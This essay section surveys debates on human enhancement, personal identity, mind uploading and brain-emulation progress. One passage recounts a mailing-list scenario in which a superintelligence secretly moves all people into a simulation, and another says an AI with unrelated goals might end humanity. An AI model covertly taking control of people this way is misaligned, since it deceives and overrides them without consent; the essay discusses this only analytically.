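The political scientist Francis Fukuyama worries more about how enhanced people would treat everyone else than about what they would lose themselves. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), he argues that human nature is the basis of equal rights. People differ in intelligence, strength and character, yet liberal democracies give them the same basic rights. Fukuyama thinks this makes sense only if they share some essential quality, which he calls "Factor X". He identifies it with the way reason, moral choice, emotion and other traits come together in a human being, rather than with any one of them. If technology changed that combination in some people, they might claim greater rights, and everyone else would have lost their best argument against that claim.

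The strongest transhumanist reply is that equal rights can have a different basis. The sociologist James Hughes proposes personhood, meaning self-awareness together with desires and plans for the future. Personhood has no degrees, so someone with more elaborate plans isn't more of a person, just as an adult forty years past the voting age doesn't get extra votes. On this view, humans and posthumans could live under the same laws despite a huge gap in ability.

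Basing rights on personhood answers Fukuyama's claim that rights need a shared human nature, but it does much less to show that posthumans would respect those rights. Agar points to chimpanzees, which arguably meet Hughes's standard already, yet people destroy their habitats, keep them in zoos and have used them in medical experiments. Bronstein reports that Agar also argues that people with very long lives would have good reason to experiment medically on unmodified humans, because they would have many more years at risk. Agar would therefore prefer to stop posthumans from coming into existence, which he says would harm nobody because none exist yet. He says any who did appear should still have full moral status.

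Enhancement could also improve how people treat one another. Blackford cites the philosopher Allen Buchanan, who sees nothing wrong with changing the bad parts of human nature if people can do it without endangering the good parts. Fukuyama doubts that the two can be separated so neatly. A person who couldn't feel aggression, for example, might also be unable to defend a friend. Whether they can be separated is an empirical question about how minds work, and the answer could differ for each trait.

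### Being designed by someone else

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas has a narrower objection, to parents choosing their children's genes. In *The Future of Human Nature*, published in English in 2003, he argues that the children might be unable to see themselves as the sole authors of their own lives. A teenager whose parents pushed her towards music can argue with them and eventually reject their plans, but she can't argue with an intention they built into her body by selecting genes for musical talent. Habermas thinks this would also damage equality, because the child could never design her parents in return. He makes an exception for preventing serious disease, since parents can reasonably assume that the child would have agreed.

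Defenders of enhancement reply that nobody chooses their own genes. A girl who got her talent by chance had no more say in it than one whose parents selected it, and early upbringing can be just as hard to undo. Parents could also choose traits that are useful in almost any life, such as good health or memory. Agar once took a similar position. According to Bronstein, his 2004 book *Liberal Eugenics* defended enhancements that enriched a child's possible life plans without constraining them.

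Transhumanists can add that technology might reduce the problem, because if adults could alter their own traits, the musician could remove what her parents had chosen. This reply is strong if she is still free to want something else, but it fails if they also chose her preferences. Habermas's argument therefore applies most strongly to minds whose makers control what they want, such as ems edited to enjoy their jobs or Brin's successors built to believe that they are human, and only weakly to an adult who freely decides to change.

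### The encyclical of 2026

In his first encyclical (a formal letter on Catholic teaching), *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV (2026) discusses transhumanism in a chapter on technology and domination. He treats transhumanism and posthumanism as "underlying narratives" in a part headed "What must not be lost", which continues with "the limit, the heart, the grandeur of the human person". He then turns to what he calls the authentic "more than human", under a heading that refers to grace and Christian humanism.

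The order of these headings suggests that the encyclical disagrees with Kurzweil for a different reason than Agar does. Agar wants people to stay close to the present human range. The encyclical keeps the hope of becoming more than human but connects it with grace, which in Catholic teaching is a gift from God that people cannot manufacture. It also places human limits beside human grandeur, whereas Kurzweil thinks the effort to overcome limits is what makes people human.

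This argument gives a transhumanist who doesn't believe in grace no reason to give up technology. A transhumanist who does believe in it could ask why grace and technology must conflict, since the Church has long supported medicine, which also pushes back human limits. Changes that made people less dependent on one another would be harder cases, because someone could value that dependence for religious or secular reasons.

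### Changing slowly

In 1998, Yudkowsky expected people to upgrade themselves until nothing was left of their old personalities. By January 2009, when he published a series of essays on what a good future would be like, he thought people should change slowly and keep their values, though he still did not want them to stop at the present human range.

One reason was practical. *Growing Up Is Hard* argues that evolution tuned each part of the brain to work with the other parts as they are, so changing one can upset the rest, as when a simple chemical imbalance leads to psychosis. Doubling the size of one region might make a person disturbed rather than more intelligent.

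*Changing Emotions* applies the same caution to feelings. Yudkowsky took the example of a man who wants a woman's brain as well as a woman's body. The request is short, but carrying it out would involve many decisions about the man's mind, such as how the new person should feel about memories of attractions she no longer shares. Yudkowsky doubted that, if he changed this way overnight, he would regard the woman who woke up as himself. He thought people should make such changes slowly and conservatively, even with a superintelligence to help them.

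His other reason, which he set out in *Value Is Fragile*, was that a future that didn't inherit human values in detail would contain almost nothing worthwhile. Leaving out a single value could be enough. For example, a mind with nearly all our values but no sense of boredom might find the best possible experience and repeat it for ever. He still wanted morality to be able to improve, since human values include ideas about how to improve them, but only in ways that people could endorse by standards they already had.

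The practical argument is strongest for living brains, which can't be restored after a failed experiment. Engineers could save a copy of an emulation, try a change and restore the copy if the change went wrong. That would make rapid experiments much safer for the original, but each failure would create a damaged mind that may be able to suffer.

Slow change doesn't protect values on its own, either, because small random changes add up. To keep 90% of someone's original character through 100 improvements, each improvement could alter only about 0.1%. People who wanted to preserve particular values would therefore have to compare each new version of themselves with the person they started as, not only with the previous version. They would also need enough time between changes to make the comparison, and rivals who skipped it could get ahead.

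## Whether the changed person survives, and how takeoff speed matters

Someone who compares each new version of herself with the person she started as assumes that she will survive each change. But surviving is different from staying recognisable. A perfect copy made as she died could seem unchanged to all her friends, even if she was gone. She might also live for 500 years in the same body and lose every trait her friends knew.

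### Changing by 1% a year

Over the centuries, this woman could replace 1% of her original neurons each year with silicon devices that do the same work, so her mind would carry on as before. Alternatively, she could keep her biological brain but revise a random 1% of her values each year.

| Years | Original neurons left in the first case | Original values left in the second case |
| --- | --- | --- |
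| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 50 | 50% | 61% |
| 100 | none | 37% |
| 300 | none | 5% |
| 500 | none | 0.7% |

The person changes very little from one year to the next, but by the end she has lost all of her original neurons or nearly all of her original values. Philosophers disagree about whether she survives because they hold different views of what a person is.

| What she is | If she replaces her neurons | If she revises her values |
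| --- | --- | --- |
| A soul | Survives if the soul stays with the new brain | Survives if the soul stays |
| A living animal | Survives while her body lives | Survives |
| A biological brain | Dies at some point | Survives |
| A chain of linked mental states | Survives | Survives, with little in common with her old self |
| Nothing beyond a body, a brain and a series of experiences | May have no deep answer | May have no deep answer |

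According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity*, most philosophers writing on the subject since the early twentieth century favour some version of the fourth view. The simplest version says that you are whoever you can remember being. In *Future Minds* (2008), the philosopher Susan Schneider quotes a problem that Thomas Reid raised for this version in 1785. A boy is flogged at school. As a young officer he captures a flag and remembers the flogging. As an old general he remembers the flag but has forgotten the flogging. By the memory test, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but the general is not the boy, which is impossible.

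Later versions avoid this by distinguishing psychological connectedness from psychological continuity. Two stages of a life are *connected* if the later mental states depend directly, and in large part, on the earlier ones. They are *continuous* if a chain of such connections links them, even if they share little directly. The general is continuous with the boy, so he is the same person. The woman who revises her values is likewise continuous with the person she was 500 years earlier, although few of their values are still directly connected.

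Animalists, who think that we are animals, can more easily say that she survives the change in her values, because her body lives on. But their view oddly implies that if surgeons moved your brain into another person's head, you would be left with an empty skull and the other person would wake up with your memories. Animalists reply that denying their view is odder, because the animal in your chair seems to be thinking, and if you are not that animal, there are two thinkers in the chair.

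Derek Parfit (1987), in *Divided Minds and the Nature of Persons*, rejects the assumption that whether a person survives a change must always have a yes or no answer. He imagines a range of operations, each replacing a different share of your cells with exact duplicates, all at once. After a 1% replacement, the person who wakes up is clearly you. After a 100% replacement, the person seems to be only a replica, since a machine could have made the same replica while you were still alive. If every case in between had a definite answer, there would be a critical percentage at which replacing a few more cells made the difference between life and death. Nobody could find it, because everyone who woke up would believe they were you.

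Parfit concludes that in the middle of the range the question is empty. He compares it to asking whether people who start a club with the name and rules of an old one have revived that club or founded another. Someone who knows everything that happened has nothing left to discover and only has to choose a description. An earlier essay (Parfit, 1973) makes the more general point that identity is all-or-nothing "in its logic", but the continuities that make it up come in degrees.

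This fits the woman's case well, since anyone can say exactly what she keeps at year 300 without deciding whether she has survived. But some cases can be clear even when the boundary is blurred. No exact number of hairs marks the start of baldness, yet some people are plainly bald. Parfit also concedes that it is hard to believe "Am I about to die?" could be a question about words. If she expects pain next week, she will want to know whether she will be the one to feel it.

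Refusing to change might not keep her alive as a person either. Vinge thought that a mind which never grew would, after a few thousand years, look more like "a repeating tape loop than a person". He expected a mind that did grow to become everything the original was and vastly more. If she grew that way, adding 1% to her values each year and dropping none, they would grow about twentyfold in 300 years. She would still have all her original values, though they would make up only 5% of the total. Random revision would also leave the original values as 5% of the total, but she would have lost nineteen out of twenty of them.

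### Whether an upload would be conscious

Uploading raises the same problem more acutely, because the change can be total and instant. Chalmers (2014) describes three kinds in *Mind Uploading*, an excerpt from his 2010 paper on the singularity. In destructive uploading, technicians freeze a brain, record it layer by layer and load the result into a computer. In gradual uploading, a tiny device attaches itself to a neuron, learns to imitate it and takes its place, then moves on to the next. Nondestructive uploading copies the brain and leaves the original intact.

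None of these methods would help the person if the result had no experiences. Chalmers argues that it would have them:

1. If each device responds exactly as its neuron did, the person behaves the same throughout and keeps saying that she is conscious.
2. If she is not conscious at the end, her consciousness either vanished suddenly or faded.
3. If it vanished suddenly, replacing one tiny part must have taken her from full consciousness to none.
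4. If it faded, there was a time when she saw only in black and white, say, while sincerely believing that she saw colours.
5. Both are very hard to believe, so she probably stays conscious.

The argument assumes that a device can copy everything that matters about what a neuron does. Its last step is the weakest, because the devices guarantee that she will report no change whatever happens to her experience, so her reports are no evidence either way. A philosopher who thinks that only living tissue can be conscious may readily accept that she would be badly wrong about her own mind. Chalmers answers that nobody knows how neurons produce consciousness either, and that nobody has found a difference in principle between neurons and silicon that would explain why only one of them could. He also predicts that people would stop doubting once their friends had partly uploaded and seemed normal.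 He is probably right, but their change of mind would not show that their friends were still conscious.

### Gradual replacement, or copying and destroying

Even a conscious upload might not be the same person as the original. Identical twins could in principle match molecule for molecule, but killing one would still end a person's life, even if the other survived. Chalmers uses an imaginary man called Dave to set out one argument that the upload would be the same person and one that it would not.

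In the first, technicians upload Dave without harming him. There are now two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave, and most people would say BioDave keeps the house and the friends because he is Dave. But if DigiDave is not Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how killing BioDave could turn DigiDave into Dave, so destructive uploading is death.

In the second, Dave has 1% of his brain replaced each month for 100 months. Each month's Dave seems to be the same man as the last, so the final one is Dave too. The same process could take hours, then minutes, then seconds. If he survives all of these, there seems to be no reason he wouldn't survive an instant replacement, and so survive destructive uploading.

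The two arguments can't both be sound. Chalmers thinks the best reply to the first is to treat the harmless upload as a case of fission, in which one person divides into two. The standard example is a patient whose two brain hemispheres go into two different bodies. Either hemisphere alone would have been enough for survival. The patient can't be both of the resulting people, since one person can't be two, but it would be strange if a second success turned survival into death. Parfit concludes that the patient is neither of them, and that this is about as good, or as bad, as ordinary survival, because what matters is that someone continues the patient's mental life. On this view, Dave could have what matters in survival through DigiDave even while BioDave lives, although this doesn't settle who legally owns the house.

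Chalmers thinks the best reply to the second argument is that the intermediate stages preserve the person from one brain to the next, and an instant replacement has no such stages. He leans towards thinking that a person would survive destructive uploading, but he would hesitate before trying it. He is reasonably confident that a person would survive gradual uploading.

Philosophers in general are no more united. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers on a teletransporter that destroys a traveller and builds a duplicate from new matter. Of those surveyed, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and 31% that the traveller dies.

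| Preferred theory of identity | Share of all respondents | Survival | Death |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychological | 34% | 67% | 22% |
| Biological | 17% | 12% | 70% |
| A further fact beyond body and mind | 12% | 33% | 47% |

Even among those who favoured a psychological theory, more than a fifth thought the traveller would die.

### Schneider's doubts

Schneider credits transhumanists with facing this problem, but she thinks their answer fails. She writes that most of them see a person as a pattern of information, which a computer could run as well as a brain. She asks how much a pattern can change and still be the same one. Erasing a few bad chess habits seems harmless, unlike erasing a whole childhood, but the upgrades that lead to superintelligence, such as a memory chip or a new sense like echolocation, fall somewhere in between. She warns that without a rule for these cases,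 such upgrades could be "the technophile's alluring path to suicide".

She also argues against gradual replacement. A duplicate of you on another planet is not you, even if the original has died. Someone who replaced 1% of their neurons at each visit to the doctor would end up made of entirely new matter, just like that duplicate. Since no single visit could be the fatal one, she concludes that something must be deeply wrong with the pattern theory.

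The missing critical percentage is also a problem for theories that tie survival to the biological brain, because it is just as hard to say how many neurons a woman can lose before that brain has gone. Parfit uses the same puzzle against anyone who expects a definite answer in every case.

Schneider's case against copying is stronger. In Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), she discusses Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, in which Jake, who has a brain tumour, pays to have his mind copied into an android. He expects a new life, but after the scan the android goes home and Jake is still ill. Schneider infers that to survive, a person must also follow an unbroken path through space and time, as Jake does when he walks out of the laboratory.

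Schneider thinks this condition would rule out uploading of any kind. But it is unclear why gradual replacement would break it, since neurons replaced one at a time inside the skull never jump from one place to another. Some things also last without an unbroken path, as when a club closes in one city and reopens in another the next day. She needs a reason to think people are less like clubs than Parfit believes.

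The philosopher Clas Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, argues that people could survive gradual replacement of their neurons but not scanning and copying. Keith Wiley and Randal Koene had argued that a person would survive both or neither. At 1,000 neurons a second, replacing a brain takes about 1,000 days, and they see no speed at which going slightly faster would start to kill the person. Weber answers that speed matters for ordinary objects. A car that gets new parts over many years is still the same car, but if a mechanic scraps every part in one day and builds the same model from new ones, the result is a different car.

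He thinks speed is only a sign of something deeper, which philosophers call immanent causation: a lasting object is the main cause of its own later states. When devices replace neurons one at a time, each new device joins a working brain and helps produce its next state. When they replace all the neurons at once, no new part works alongside an old one.

This explains why the intermediate stages might matter, and it gives a cautious person a reason to prefer the slow method. But the causal link weakens gradually as the replacement gets faster, so someone who chose a ten-minute process would still not know whether it was slow enough.

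### How the early writers connected speed with human change

A person can choose the slow method only if there is time for it. In 1993, Vinge contrasted AI with what he called intelligence amplification (IA), in which people become more capable by working ever more closely with computers. He thought IA was probably a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI alone, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. He proposed projects ranging from chess tournaments for human-computer teams to direct links between brains and computers.

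Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification (IA) would also be safer, but he was disappointed. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that humans have instincts for deadly competition that evolved over millions of years, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an amplified human.

Yudkowsky disagreed, and thought AI would be a quicker route than human enhancement. On 12 September 1998, he replied to Finney's observation that the singularity in one of Vinge's novels seemed to come from technology that joined people into a group mind. Yudkowsky called enhancement a "Slow Horizon". Cleverer people have to invent better technology before it can make anyone cleverer, whereas an AI can improve itself directly. He expected surgical enhancement to need years of lead time and, to work really well, to begin in infancy.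 He thought a few enhanced specialists might help to write the first such AI, "but we will not actually be the Singularity".

If each round has to wait 20 years for a child to grow up, five rounds take a century. An AI that trained a successor every three months would complete 80 rounds before the first child grew up. So far, events have supported Yudkowsky's comparison of AI with changes to the brain. Vinge's milder proposals have done better, since people now work with AI every day through ordinary screens.

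In April 2002, a member of the mailing list that had debated Vinge's essay described the hardest takeoff he had heard of. In its last few minutes, an AI writes all of its own software and then moves every living mind into a simulation so smoothly that nobody notices. He wondered whether the simulated people would get suspicious when AI failed to arrive, and Yudkowsky replied, "Suure AI has stagnated for fifty years." Yudkowsky said that any superintelligence "worthy of the name" could move people into a simulation unnoticed, but that doing it to people who hadn't agreed would violate "Friendliness", his term for the goals a safe AI should have. He knew of only one person who had discussed uploading unwilling people to save computing resources, and thought that person might have changed his mind.

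In his answer, what happens to people depends on the AI's goals, not on how ready they are for change or what technology they have by then.

In 1998 Finney had described a less abrupt possibility, in which new ideas might leave the laboratories far faster than society could absorb them. Some people would push ahead, others would hang back, and others would try to hold everyone together. He called the strain "social shear", and observed that shear in materials often ends in a sudden break. Hanson replied that there had always been more ideas than people could use, and that the speed of absorption had long limited growth. His point holds for inventions in general, but late adopters of the telephone could still talk to early ones, whereas people who had altered their minds or lifespans might no longer want the same laws, jobs or families as those who hadn't.

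### Months or decades

A takeoff of 18 months would end before most people could change themselves in any important way. At 1% a year, the woman would have revised 1.5% of her values by then. To revise half of them in that time, she would have to change nearly 4% each month, with little chance to find out whether she regretted the changes.

What happened to people would then depend mainly on what the AI's makers had built it to do, and on whether they had succeeded. An AI that carried out each person's considered wishes could let some people stay as they were and help others change over centuries. One built to protect humanity in its present form might keep people recognisable even if they wanted to change. If the AI's goals had nothing to do with people, humanity might not survive. People therefore wouldn't necessarily change quickly after a fast takeoff, but the important decisions would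 come early, and a small number of developers and officials would make most of them.

This conclusion is weaker if the world is slow to absorb a superintelligence's discoveries, because people would then have time to choose even after a fast takeoff.

A takeoff of decades gives people that time in any case. They could try small changes, watch what happened to those who went first, and pass laws about who may alter a child or copy a mind, all of which would make it easier to stay recognisable if they wanted to. If the woman changed by 1% a year, she would keep 74% of her original values after 30 years. But a slow takeoff also gives competition more time to change people before any superintelligence exists. If employers preferred people who adapted quickly and she changed by 5% a year to keep up, she would keep only 21% over the same period.

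### How near the means are

A small number of patients have received brain implants. In November 2026, the American drug regulator allowed Elon Musk's company Neuralink to begin a pivotal trial, the kind that can support a later request to sell a device, but it has not approved the implant itself. *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (Dent, 2026) reports that the trial is for people with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body. A robot inserts flexible threads into the brain, and software interprets the signals they pick up. One man with ALS has used the implant to type. *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman, 2026) quotes the company as saying that more than 30 people have taken part in its work.

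These devices restore abilities lost to illness, which is far from making anyone superhuman. Vinge recognised this gap in 1993. He thought a link carrying 100 bits a second would greatly help people who had had strokes. He also thought that plugging into the optic nerve could carry about a million bits a second, but would need a huge web of very precisely placed electrodes.

Emulation is further off. Researchers need to map a brain's wiring and work out how the mapped parts behave. The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* treats these two tasks as largely independent. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* gives the size of the problem for five species.

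| Animal | Neurons | How many times more a human has |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Roundworm | about 300 | 290 million |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | 860,000 |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | 610,000 |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 1,200 |
| Human | about 86 billion | 1 |

Scientists have mapped the wiring of a whole adult fly's brain. But according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, nobody has recorded the activity of any animal's full brain neuron by neuron. The report describes faithful emulations of animals with under a million neurons as increasingly plausible, perhaps within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars or less. It lists data as the main obstacle, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

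Computers can already run large brain models. Dueweke (2025) describes a simulation of a whole mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion connections, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. But without a complete recording of a real mouse's brain, nobody can check whether such a model would think or remember as that mouse did.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) shows the cost of mapping a brain falling from about $16,000 per neuron in 1986 towards $1 by 2030. At $1, a map of one human brain would cost $86 billion. Reaching that price would require a steep fall from the $100–300 per neuron implied by a 2023 estimate from the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity. The estimate, which Schons cites in *Building Brains on a Computer*, is $200–300 million to image a mouse brain and another $7–21 billion for people to correct the computer's tracing of the wires.

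AI could help a lot with this, because over 95% of Wellcome's estimate was for human proofreading. At first, it could help less with the imaging. Wellcome expected imaging a mouse brain to take 20 electron microscopes about five years. If the work scales with the number of neurons, a human brain would take about 120,000 microscope-years, so finishing within an 18-month takeoff would require some 80,000 microscopes. A superintelligence might design much faster microscopes, but factories would still have to build them.

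Recording brain activity may be harder to speed up. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* reports that scientists can now record up to millions of neurons at once in small animals, about 100 times as many as 25 years ago. Starting from a million and improving at that pace, they would need roughly another 60 years to reach the 86 billion in a human brain. They could avoid most of that wait if they learned to infer how neurons behave from their structure and chemistry, and *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* urges the field to work on this. AI seems well suited to the task, but nobody has measured how many years it would save.

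Gradual uploading, the method Chalmers considers safest, is the furthest away. Replacing 1% of a human brain's neurons a year means installing about 27 working substitutes every second, and Neuralink's threads read signals from neurons but don't replace them. Emulation research is heading towards scanning preserved brains, the method philosophers disagree about most. If superintelligence arrives first, anyone who wants to upload gradually will probably have to wait for it to invent the means, and will depend on its willingness to offer them.
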